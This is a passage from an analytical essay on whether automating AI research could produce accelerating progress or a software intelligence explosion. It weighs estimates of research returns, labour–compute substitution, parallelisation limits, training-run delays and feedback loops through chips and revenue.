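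The value of 1.4 comes from Chan and colleagues, who averaged Ho and Whitfill's (2025) central estimates for three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. A bigger problem is that computing power grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra computing power.

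λ is also hard to estimate when growth is steady. Cunningham and colleagues show that if effort and efficiency have both grown at constant rates, researchers can calculate the ratio of λ to β from those rates, but not either number by itself. A λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.29 would fit the same history as a λ of 1.4 with a β of 1.01. To tell them apart, researchers need periods when effort grew unusually fast or slowly, and the history of modern AI is short.

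A λ of about 0.4 matches a guess by Greenblatt and Lifland in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine a company with 50 times as many researchers as a future frontier company, each working 50 times as fast, but with no more computing power. Their best guess is that its algorithms would improve about 20 times as fast. Getting 20 times the progress from 2,500 times the labour implies a λ of 0.38, or less after accounting for the researchers also being better.

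So the high value applies when chips multiply along with researchers, and the low one when only labour grows. A company that adds AI researchers faster than it can buy hardware is closer to the low case. I still wouldn't rely on 0.4, because it rests on two people's intuition. METR's assessment of Anthropic is mild evidence for a higher value, because agents that still needed frequent human help seem to have sped up progress considerably.

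Neither value is reliable at a thousand times the effort. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. With a λ of 1.4, a thousand times the effort would cut this to about 12 minutes. If a small training run takes about a week, researchers would have to achieve about 800 doublings before seeing their first result. Economists have mostly tested such equations on industries that improve by a few percent a year.

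With a λ of 0.4, each doubling would take nearly nine days, which is less absurd. But λ may change as effort grows. Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 for a company that grows from 800 employees to 4,000, and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. If λ falls like this, a thousandfold increase in headcount brings less than 16 times the progress. It could bring more if much of the new labour came from faster or better researchers, because they don't duplicate work the way additional researchers do.

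### A ceiling on useful effort

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) finds it implausible that a company could reach any rate of progress by adding enough researchers, as any fixed λ above zero implies. The paper's example is doubling a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do this with today's tools, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

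Research also differs from manufacturing in that a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing, whereas a second, identical factory doubles the output of robots. Extra researchers help only if they can split a problem into different useful pieces, work on them at the same time and fit the results together. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelisation technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents on one project. In Trammell's model, useful effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that parallelisation technology can absorb.

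Suppose today's tools let AI research use the work of at most 50,000 people, and the field starts with 10,000. Multiplying the effort by ten or by a thousand then has the same effect as multiplying it by five. With a λ of 0.7, algorithms would improve about three times as fast in either case.

Such a ceiling wouldn't show up in past data if the field has never reached it. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. Frontier companies have doubled or tripled their staff in a year without an obvious collapse in their pace, so the ceiling seems a bigger problem for a thousandfold increase than for a tenfold one.

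Trammell gives two reasons why there would be a ceiling. Some experiments have steps that must happen in order, and more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on where to look next. This coordination should be easier for AIs than for people, since a new copy starts with everything the others know and can immediately read their code and experiment logs. The ceiling might therefore jump when AI takes over the research, but it would still be finite, and raising it further would take more research.

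What happens after that depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the effort, it never matters.
- If it rises more slowly than the effort but faster than the software improves, progress can still accelerate, though less sharply.
- If it only just supports steady growth, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody has measured this. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period to find the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work. The closest test so far is METR's, which also used the speedrun. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' gains roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while spending on human labour continued to produce gains. But METR was testing how far an agent could get with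 a bigger budget. The gains may have levelled off because the agents ran out of good ideas, which is a different problem from having too many researchers to coordinate.

### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland reached their guess of 20 by comparing three companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of labour. They measured the computing power in H100-years, the work that one Nvidia H100 chip does in a year.

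| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Nobody above the current median | Like a frontier company's staff | All world-class |
| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

The automated company has 200,000 AI researchers who work for a year and think 50 times as fast as people. The slow company shows what would happen to a normal company if its staff were fewer, weaker and 50 times slower.

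Greenblatt and Lifland think the normal company could match the slow company's year of progress in a tenth of the time or less. More and better labour would therefore make the normal company at least ten times as fast as the slow one. The step from the normal company to the automated one is similar: working time again grows 50-fold and quality improves, but headcount grows 50-fold instead of fivefold, to allow for the diminishing value of extra staff. This step should therefore also bring at least a tenfold speed-up. Anyone who expects the automated company to gain little has to explain why the slow company would lose so much, or accept that today's researchers could work 50 times slower without much harm to progress.

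One possible explanation is that companies have adapted to their present mix of inputs. A company that spends its money well hires people and buys chips until another dollar spent on either would help equally. From that point, having far less of one input could hurt a lot, while having far more of it could help only a little. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the water gets far less wheat, but a hundred times the water on the same land hardly adds any.

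They doubt that this makes a big difference. The computing power used in AI research grew by a factor of more than ten million between 2012 and 2025, and the field kept progressing throughout, so progress can't depend on one narrow range of inputs. They also imagine aliens who have as much computing power as we do, but who think 50 times more slowly and have only median researchers. To the aliens, our normal company would look like an automated one. The aliens would be wrong to argue that faster labour would barely help them because their companies already had the right balance of labour and computing power. We would need a specific reason to think that our position is different.

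The argument about past growth in computing power is weaker than it looks. The growth took more than a decade, which gave researchers time to change how they worked, and the models they were trying to improve got bigger too. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models, the number they can run may hardly have changed. In that case, we can infer little from this history about a company whose labour grows a thousandfold while the number of such experiments it can run stays the same.

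The aliens show that being in balance doesn't alone prove that more labour would be useless. But we might still expect limited gains if researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips.

### How far labour can replace chips

The elasticity of substitution σ measures this. Earlier it described how easily work on one research task could replace work on another, whereas here it describes how easily labour can replace computing power. Let L be research labour and H the hardware available for experiments, each set to 1 today, and give them equal weight:

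research output = [½ × H^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With H still at 1, output approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 2, so an unlimited number of researchers could at most double output. If σ is 0.8, the ceiling is 2^4, or 16.

| σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Unlimited labour |
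|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

These are also the multipliers on algorithmic progress if λ is 1. A smaller λ would reduce them. For example, a λ of 0.7 would lower the ceiling of 16 to about 7.

Across the range of σ in the table, the result varies by a factor of only 2.5 for ten times the labour, but by a factor of 165 for a thousand times. The ceilings also depend on the assumption of equal weights. If hardware counted for three quarters of the total instead of half, the ceiling at a σ of 0.8 would fall from 16 to about 3.

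The same formula shows how the wheat objection could be right. At a σ of 0.5, cutting the slow company's labour to a fiftieth reduces its output about 25-fold, while raising the automated company's labour 50-fold doesn't quite double its output. At a σ of 0.8 the two effects are much closer, with an 11-fold loss and a 4.5-fold gain.

### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies respond to prices. Suppose the cost of computing power halves relative to a researcher's wage. If companies then use four times as much computing power per researcher, σ is 2, and if they use only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5.

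They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They used chip rental rates as the price of computing power.

The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, labour substitutes well for computing power, and a shortage of chips would not stop a large AI workforce from speeding up research.

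Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. In the second version, researchers need experiments at close to the scale of the company's largest models, so the second input is the number of such experiments the company can run. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

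Both results come from the same spending pattern. Over the period, companies spent more and more on computing power relative to wages. Computing power was getting cheaper, and by the first account companies switched to it for that reason. But the largest models were growing so fast that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. By the second account, companies kept paying for these experiments because people couldn't replace them.

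The data can't show which account is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in each company and year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. An error in that ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant. If the true ratio changed, both results could be off, and the second could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

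The contrast between the two versions held up in several checks, such as leaving out 2024 or using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. The optimistic result weakened in one check, where Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently and the first version gave a σ of 0.89. That is slightly below 1, so there would be a ceiling, but with equal weights the ceiling would be above 300.

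I find the pessimistic version more informative about how research works, but the optimistic one is better measured. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were what mattered. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

A company could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams more labour and others more computing power, then comparing their progress. Hiring people for this would be expensive, but using AI agents as the extra labour would be cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a still cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling both would help far more than doubling either alone, labour and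 computing power are probably strong complements.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

The disagreement is largely about whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If a company can learn what it needs from training runs a thousandth the size of its main one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments as they could at full size.

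Researchers already predict how a large model would perform by training several much smaller ones of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Chan and colleagues think that further research could plausibly improve these predictions. If AI researchers learned to trust experiments at a ten-thousandth of full size instead of a thousandth, they could run ten times as many on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version, this is one of the few ways more labour could relieve the shortage.

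But small experiments can mislead. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or even harm it. Some ideas can't be tested on a small model. A method for teaching a model to use a web browser, for example, will look worthless on a model too weak to follow the instructions.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, algorithms have improved so much that the company could train a model roughly as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, in a week on 100 H100s. With 10 million chips, it could run tens of thousands of such experiments at once. This is a strong reply only if those experiments teach researchers what they need to know. Experiments near the frontier would still need about as much compute as before, because the same algorithms would let the company train a better main model.

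A company could respond by training a smaller main model. If it made its main training run ten times smaller, it could run ten times as many experiments near that size. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, so the smaller run would set the company back about a year at today's pace. If algorithms then improved several times as fast, the company would soon make up the loss.

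Some research needs few or no experiments. An engineer who rewrites a program to use chips more efficiently can check the result by timing it. Improving the tools that a finished model uses doesn't require training a new model. A company with plenty of labour and few chips would presumably do more of this work, though nobody knows how much of it there is.

### When new ideas need bigger computers

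More experiments may not be enough if the best ideas help only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for the largest. The switch to the Transformer also reduced compute needs more for larger models.

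The usual definition of effective compute leaves no room for this. It multiplies algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T, so a tenfold gain in A is worth the same on any computer. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company doesn't have enough chips to benefit. Under the usual definition, capability would have risen to 100,000. If AI were anything like the extreme case, a huge research workforce might invent excellent algorithms and then have to wait years for computers large enough to use them.

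This is also a reason to distrust the historical λ of 1.4. Past researchers worked with ever larger computers, which made their ideas look more valuable than they would have been on a fixed stock of chips.

The same finding has a more optimistic explanation. Companies expected to have more chips each year, so they looked for algorithms that worked well at large scale and had little reason to look for others. A company that couldn't get more chips would have its researchers look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress on fixed hardware may still be possible this way. But the past decade can't show how fast that progress would be, because companies weren't pursuing it.

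### The length of a training run

Even with enough chips, researchers have to wait for results. If each round of experiments takes a week and depends on the last, a company gets 52 rounds a year however many researchers it has. To make ten years of progress in one year, it would have to learn ten times as much from each round, perhaps by testing many more ideas at once. To go a thousand times as fast, it would have to learn as much in a week as it used to learn in 19 years.

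Main training runs take even longer, sometimes three months or more. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much this would slow an otherwise rapid acceleration. They mention that a company can keep improving the same model after its main run instead of starting again, and that more efficient training takes less time to reach a given level of capability. It isn't clear how much either would reduce the delay.

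A rough calculation suggests that long training runs would be a manageable problem if algorithms improved ten times faster than they do today. During a three-month run, algorithms would advance as much as they now do in two and a half years, so the new model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. An AI company could instead wait for better algorithms, then train for nine days on the same chips, using a tenth of the compute. If efficiency improves tenfold a year at today's pace, faster research would make up for the smaller amount of compute in about five weeks, and the company would have the model about six weeks sooner. If efficiency improves only 2.5-fold a year at today's pace, the wait alone would take about 13 weeks, as long as the original run, so the shorter run wouldn't be worth it.

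If AI research progressed a thousand times faster than it does today, a three-month training run would have to shrink to about two hours to keep pace. Training is largely a sequence of small updates to the model, each starting from the result of the last. Adding chips can speed up each update only so far. Trammell notes that shortening the sequence itself would take better technology, such as faster chips, which a company can't get from better software alone.

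## Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Adding researchers speeds up AI progress, but the speed-up fades as ideas get harder to find. It could last, or even grow, if each improvement in AI added enough research labour to produce the next one. The available estimates suggest that this is slightly more likely than not once AI can do all of the research, but that today's partial automation isn't enough. Plausible changes to the inputs of these estimates can reverse either conclusion.

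### Fizzle or explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company knows how to run its AI on half the computing power, so the same chips now run two researchers.

Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, because the easy ideas are gone. Two researchers need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

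Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. An endless series of such doublings would take 2 / (1 − 0.75), or eight months, in total, after which efficiency would be infinite. Physical limits would stop the doublings well before then, but progress could become extremely fast first.

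Progress is at the threshold between speeding up and slowing down if each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. The larger workforce then just keeps up, and every doubling takes two months.

### The condition for acceleration

The progress equation gives the same three outcomes. With research effort E and algorithmic efficiency A, it was

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

Once AI does all the research, effort depends on A. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

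growth rate = (kA)^λ / A^β = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually compare the two with the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort.

- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays there.

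In the toy model λ is 1, and r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

Progress can be fast even if the acceleration fizzles. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They guess that the best systems now improve by roughly that much in a year, partly because they use more chips. If r were 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

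The step E = kA is somewhat doubtful. It is reasonable when better software reduces the compute needed to run an AI researcher. But a company may instead use better software to train a more capable AI, and then the equation holds only if doubling training efficiency is worth exactly as much as doubling the workforce. Chan and colleagues, who use this assumption, call it potentially questionable.

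### Estimating r from human research

Researchers can estimate r before full automation. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, E^λ must have grown as fast as A^β, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if the number of researchers doubled every 12 months and efficiency doubled every 8 months, r would be 1.5.

For the three subfields in which Ho and Whitfill counted authors, the central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third interval excludes values below 1, at which the acceleration would fizzle out.

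Counting authors can make the estimate of r too high or too low. If efficiency doubled every year while the number of authors doubled every two years, the estimated r would be 2. But if most of the useful ideas came from a neighbouring field that doubled in size every year, the true r would be closer to 1. Leaving out the neighbouring field would make no difference if it grew at the same rate as the field Ho and Whitfill counted.

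Other biases have a clearer direction. The growth in computing power that may have inflated λ would inflate r too, but most estimates leave out improvements after the first stage of training, such as better tools for the finished model, and including them would raise r. The estimates measure the efficiency of training AI, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends most directly on the efficiency of running it. Nobody knows how similar the two values of r are.

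Eth and Davidson collected similar estimates by Epoch AI for other kinds of software. The central values were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. After allowing for gains not included in these figures, they put r for AI software at 1 to 4. They lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware stays fixed.

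Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, makes this kind of adjustment in steps, starting with Epoch AI's figure for image recognition and ending at a median of 1.2. A software intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration from better software alone.

| Consideration | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
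| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after its main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger computers to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

Every step after the first involves a lot of guesswork. Davidson and Houlden, for instance, got from 1.4 to 2.8 by assuming that doubling training efficiency was worth two doublings of the workforce. Simple machine-learning experiments had pointed to 1.7, and studies of human productivity to 2.5. With 1.7, the same adjustments give a final r of 1.0, exactly on the dividing line, and with 2.5 they give 1.5.

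### Ten times faster after 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's values. Averaged across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency would then multiply the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before.

Progress becomes ten times faster after log₂(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues used 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is their estimate of today's pace, and rounded the number of doublings up to nine:

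4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation assumes that AI can do all the research from the first day, and that neither compute nor data runs short. It is conservative in starting at today's pace, because full automation would probably bring a sudden increase in research labour. If progress first jumped to eight times today's pace, the next tenfold increase would take about two months instead of 17.

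In the equation, efficiency also becomes infinite less than two months after the 17 months end, so the equation can't be used to predict what happens much later.

The 17-month figure depends heavily on the individual values of λ and β, which researchers know less well than their ratio. The next table keeps r at about 1.4 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times faster | Gain in efficiency by then |
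|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 31 months | 100,000-fold |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 55 months | a billionfold |

With the lowest values, progress still accelerates, but it takes more than four years and a billionfold gain in efficiency to become ten times faster. Software might reach its limits before then. A λ of around 0.4 matches Greenblatt and Lifland's guess for a company whose labour grows while its chips don't, which is the situation here. So even someone who is confident that r is above 1 shouldn't be confident that progress would become ten times faster within two years.

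### The loop before full automation

AI already does some of the research, so some of the loop already exists. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it is strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if staff and computing power stopped growing. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%
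- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of points a model gains per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency

They use 1 for the first number, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Effort here includes chips as well as people, so this number isn't the same quantity as Ho and Whitfill's r. They use 6.5 for the third number, based on the relationship between models' scores and the compute used to train them. This means scores rise by about 4.5 points each time efficiency doubles.

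They have almost no evidence on how much each point adds to research effort, so they calculate how much it must add for the product to exceed 1. The answer is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a one-point gain, would therefore have to raise Anthropic's research effort by more than about 15%.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported averages about 9% a point over 16 points. The product is then

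1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

On these figures, doubling efficiency today produces AI good enough to raise research effort by nearly half. To sustain an acceleration, doubling efficiency would have to double research effort, as Chan and colleagues assume it does after full automation.

A company below the threshold can still be speeding up, as METR believes Anthropic is. It is adding staff and chips, and each new model adds some effort. But the acceleration would fade if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

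The comparison of 9% with 15% rests on weak inputs. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers people's output, which is only part of research effort. If labour and chips contributed equally, a fourfold gain in labour would double research effort, an increase of about 4% per point.

But 9% is also an average over more than a year of models, and the recent ones have probably added more per point than the early ones. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, the latest models would be raising it by about 15% per point (2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15), which is right at the threshold.

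The threshold could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues took the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. Epoch AI's best guess for the whole process is tenfold a year. With that figure, the first number becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to 7%. The 9% would then be above the threshold, so the loop would already be sustaining itself.

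The threshold may also be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has produced less progress than the calculation assumes.

So the calculation can't show whether the loop is already strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues call it very rough, and they expect the gain per point to keep rising. The calculation is mainly useful for showing what to measure. For example, a company could test whether its newest model raises research output by 5% or 15% over the previous one.

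The basic model also treats all efficiency gains alike. In an extension, Cunningham and colleagues separate the efficiency of training AI from the efficiency of running it. If AI runs more efficiently, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who can then improve training. This adds a second loop. If the first loop has a strength of 0.56, the second would have to supply another 0.44 for the acceleration to sustain itself. They think the second loop is weak at present, because the agents in METR's speedrun test gained little from budgets above a few thousand dollars. If a company can't get much from running its agents for longer, making them cheaper to run won't help its research much either.

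### Loops through chips and money

Companies will keep buying chips. Better AI earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips produce better AI. AI can also help design the chips. These loops can support an acceleration that software alone couldn't.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give a general theory of such connected loops. Their rule, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, can be illustrated with two quantities, software and chips. Suppose that when the quality of software is 1% higher, software research produces improvements 0.8% faster. Improvements would have to come more than 1% faster for growth to accelerate. Suppose also that 1% more chips leads to only 0.8% more new chips a month.

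Chips and software can also speed up each other's growth. If 1% more chips speeds up software research by 0.3%, and 1% better software raises chip production by 0.3%, then raising both by 1% increases the amount added to each by 1.1%, so growth in both accelerates, although neither would accelerate alone.

The theory therefore weakens the argument that a few hard-to-automate tasks would prevent an explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite these bottlenecks. Mathematically, research labour and economic output become infinite in finite time, so, like the toy model, the result can describe only the early part of the process.

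Hardware research has had high returns. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing power about seven times, or about five times for the graphics chips used in AI, though they say both figures may be somewhat too high. But new chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately.

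The link from AI to money is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year, but investors still finance most of the companies' spending. AI's effect on the wider economy has been small so far. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the respondents expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. An acceleration that relied on economic growth to pay for chips would need much larger effects than these.

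### How much progress before it stops?

Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there, because software on fixed hardware can improve only so far. Davidson and Houlden simulated how much progress would come first. Their simulation holds the stock of chips fixed and starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

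Davidson and Houlden first estimated the immediate jump in the pace of software progress. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply a factor of 10 when asked directly, and 28 when asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements by then.

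They then estimated how far software could improve. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 calculations by adulthood, and they assumed that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28 calculations. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold gain, with a range from 100-fold to a millionfold.

Davidson and Houlden think software could go far beyond the brain. People learn from little data relative to the size of their brains, and spend only part of their time learning anything relevant to their work. Biology also rules out some methods that computers can use. The two researchers estimated the factor software could gain by avoiding each of these limits and multiplied the factors together, then lowered the top of the range in case they had counted some gains twice. They arrived at another 4 to 10 tenfold gains, for a total of 6 to 16.

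This is the weakest part of their work, as they acknowledge. Even the low end of their range, a millionfold total gain, would be far larger than any efficiency gain on record. By comparison, the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold.

In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. At the median values, r starts at 1.2 with 11 tenfold gains still available. It drops to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, after slightly less than two tenfold gains, and progress slows from then on. Before that, progress accelerates gently, because each doubling of software initially raises the pace by only about 3.5%. Most of the extra speed in the median case comes from the initial jump, not from the loop.

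Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different values from their ranges, and got these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

They attribute half of recent progress to growing compute, so three years of progress here requires six years' worth of software improvements.

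They also put the probability that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%. That figure follows from the range they chose for r, 0.4 to 3.6, because 58% of that range lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale. It reflects their judgement about r and isn't further evidence for it.

According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that would amount to roughly one year of normal progress. AI 2027, by contrast, forecasts a much faster explosion. Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20% chance of one faster than the median scenario in AI 2027.

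In the simulation, full automation happens suddenly, but in reality it would probably arrive gradually. In a version where AI's contribution builds up over five years, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one is about 30%, instead of about 20%. This version begins earlier, when fewer of the good ideas have been found, so Davidson and Houlden also gave it a higher r and more room for improvement. Those choices probably explain the increase.

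### Delays between rounds

The equations assume that every improvement contributes to research immediately. In practice, a company often has to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. Chan and colleagues cite Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) for a theoretical treatment of how the time between rounds of research could affect an intelligence explosion.

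In the toy model's explosive case, each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last. If the company could use its discoveries only when it finished a new model every two months, it would have 32 AI researchers after eight months instead of an infinite number. The fixed delay prevents infinite growth in finite time in this example, but progress still accelerates because a larger workforce gets more done in each round. The first three rounds would bring one doubling each, the next two would bring two each, and the sixth would bring four.

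A company could also shorten the delay. In Eth and Davidson's example, training runs take two months and training becomes 30 times more efficient. The company could cut the next run to a third of the length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

Davidson and Houlden tested this by assuming that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and that each halving uses up one doubling of efficiency. The probabilities in their table hardly changed. One reason is that the adjustment works in both directions, so when progress slows, the company can train its models for longer, which makes them better. But the test assumes that efficiency gains can always shorten a training run, and the sequential steps in training may prevent that.

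### Why a spurt may fade

An acceleration can also stop long before software reaches its limits if AI is much better at some parts of the research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues call this short-lived acceleration a growth spurt.

Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from generating practice problems and the other half from the calculations that update the model. AI learns to make the calculations cheaper but can't make the practice problems cheaper to generate. Someone who looked only at the calculations would see accelerating progress, but by the speed-up formula the overall gain could never exceed a factor of two.

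Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, even a perfect programmer can at most double its speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with changes that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs. The first signs of acceleration are therefore likely to come from easily checked changes, where progress may also run out soonest. To tell whether an acceleration will last, researchers would need to know which kinds of algorithms are improving faster and how much each can still improve.

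Even with better algorithms, AI developers may also run short of training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly replaced internet data by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research because an agent can change some training code and quickly find out whether it runs faster, whereas a model learning biology may have to wait for laboratory results.

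The loop could therefore keep going even if AI improves unevenly, because it only needs AI to get better at the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. An AI company's models might improve ever faster at mathematics and at speeding up their own training, but no faster than before at work where success is hard to check.

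## What would a world with ten times the AI research effort look like?

With ten times the research effort, AI might improve only 2.5 times as fast if the returns to extra labour are as small as low estimates suggest. A year's worth of advances would then take about five months. If AI improved ten times as fast, they would take about five weeks.

The slower version is close to the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign there of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of the obstacles several times during the work and has no confidence in that conclusion.

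### Twelve months at two speeds

The table uses Anthropic's pace before October 2025 as the baseline. It assumes that each higher pace lasts a whole year, and that a company used to release a major model every four months.

| | Old pace | 2.5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
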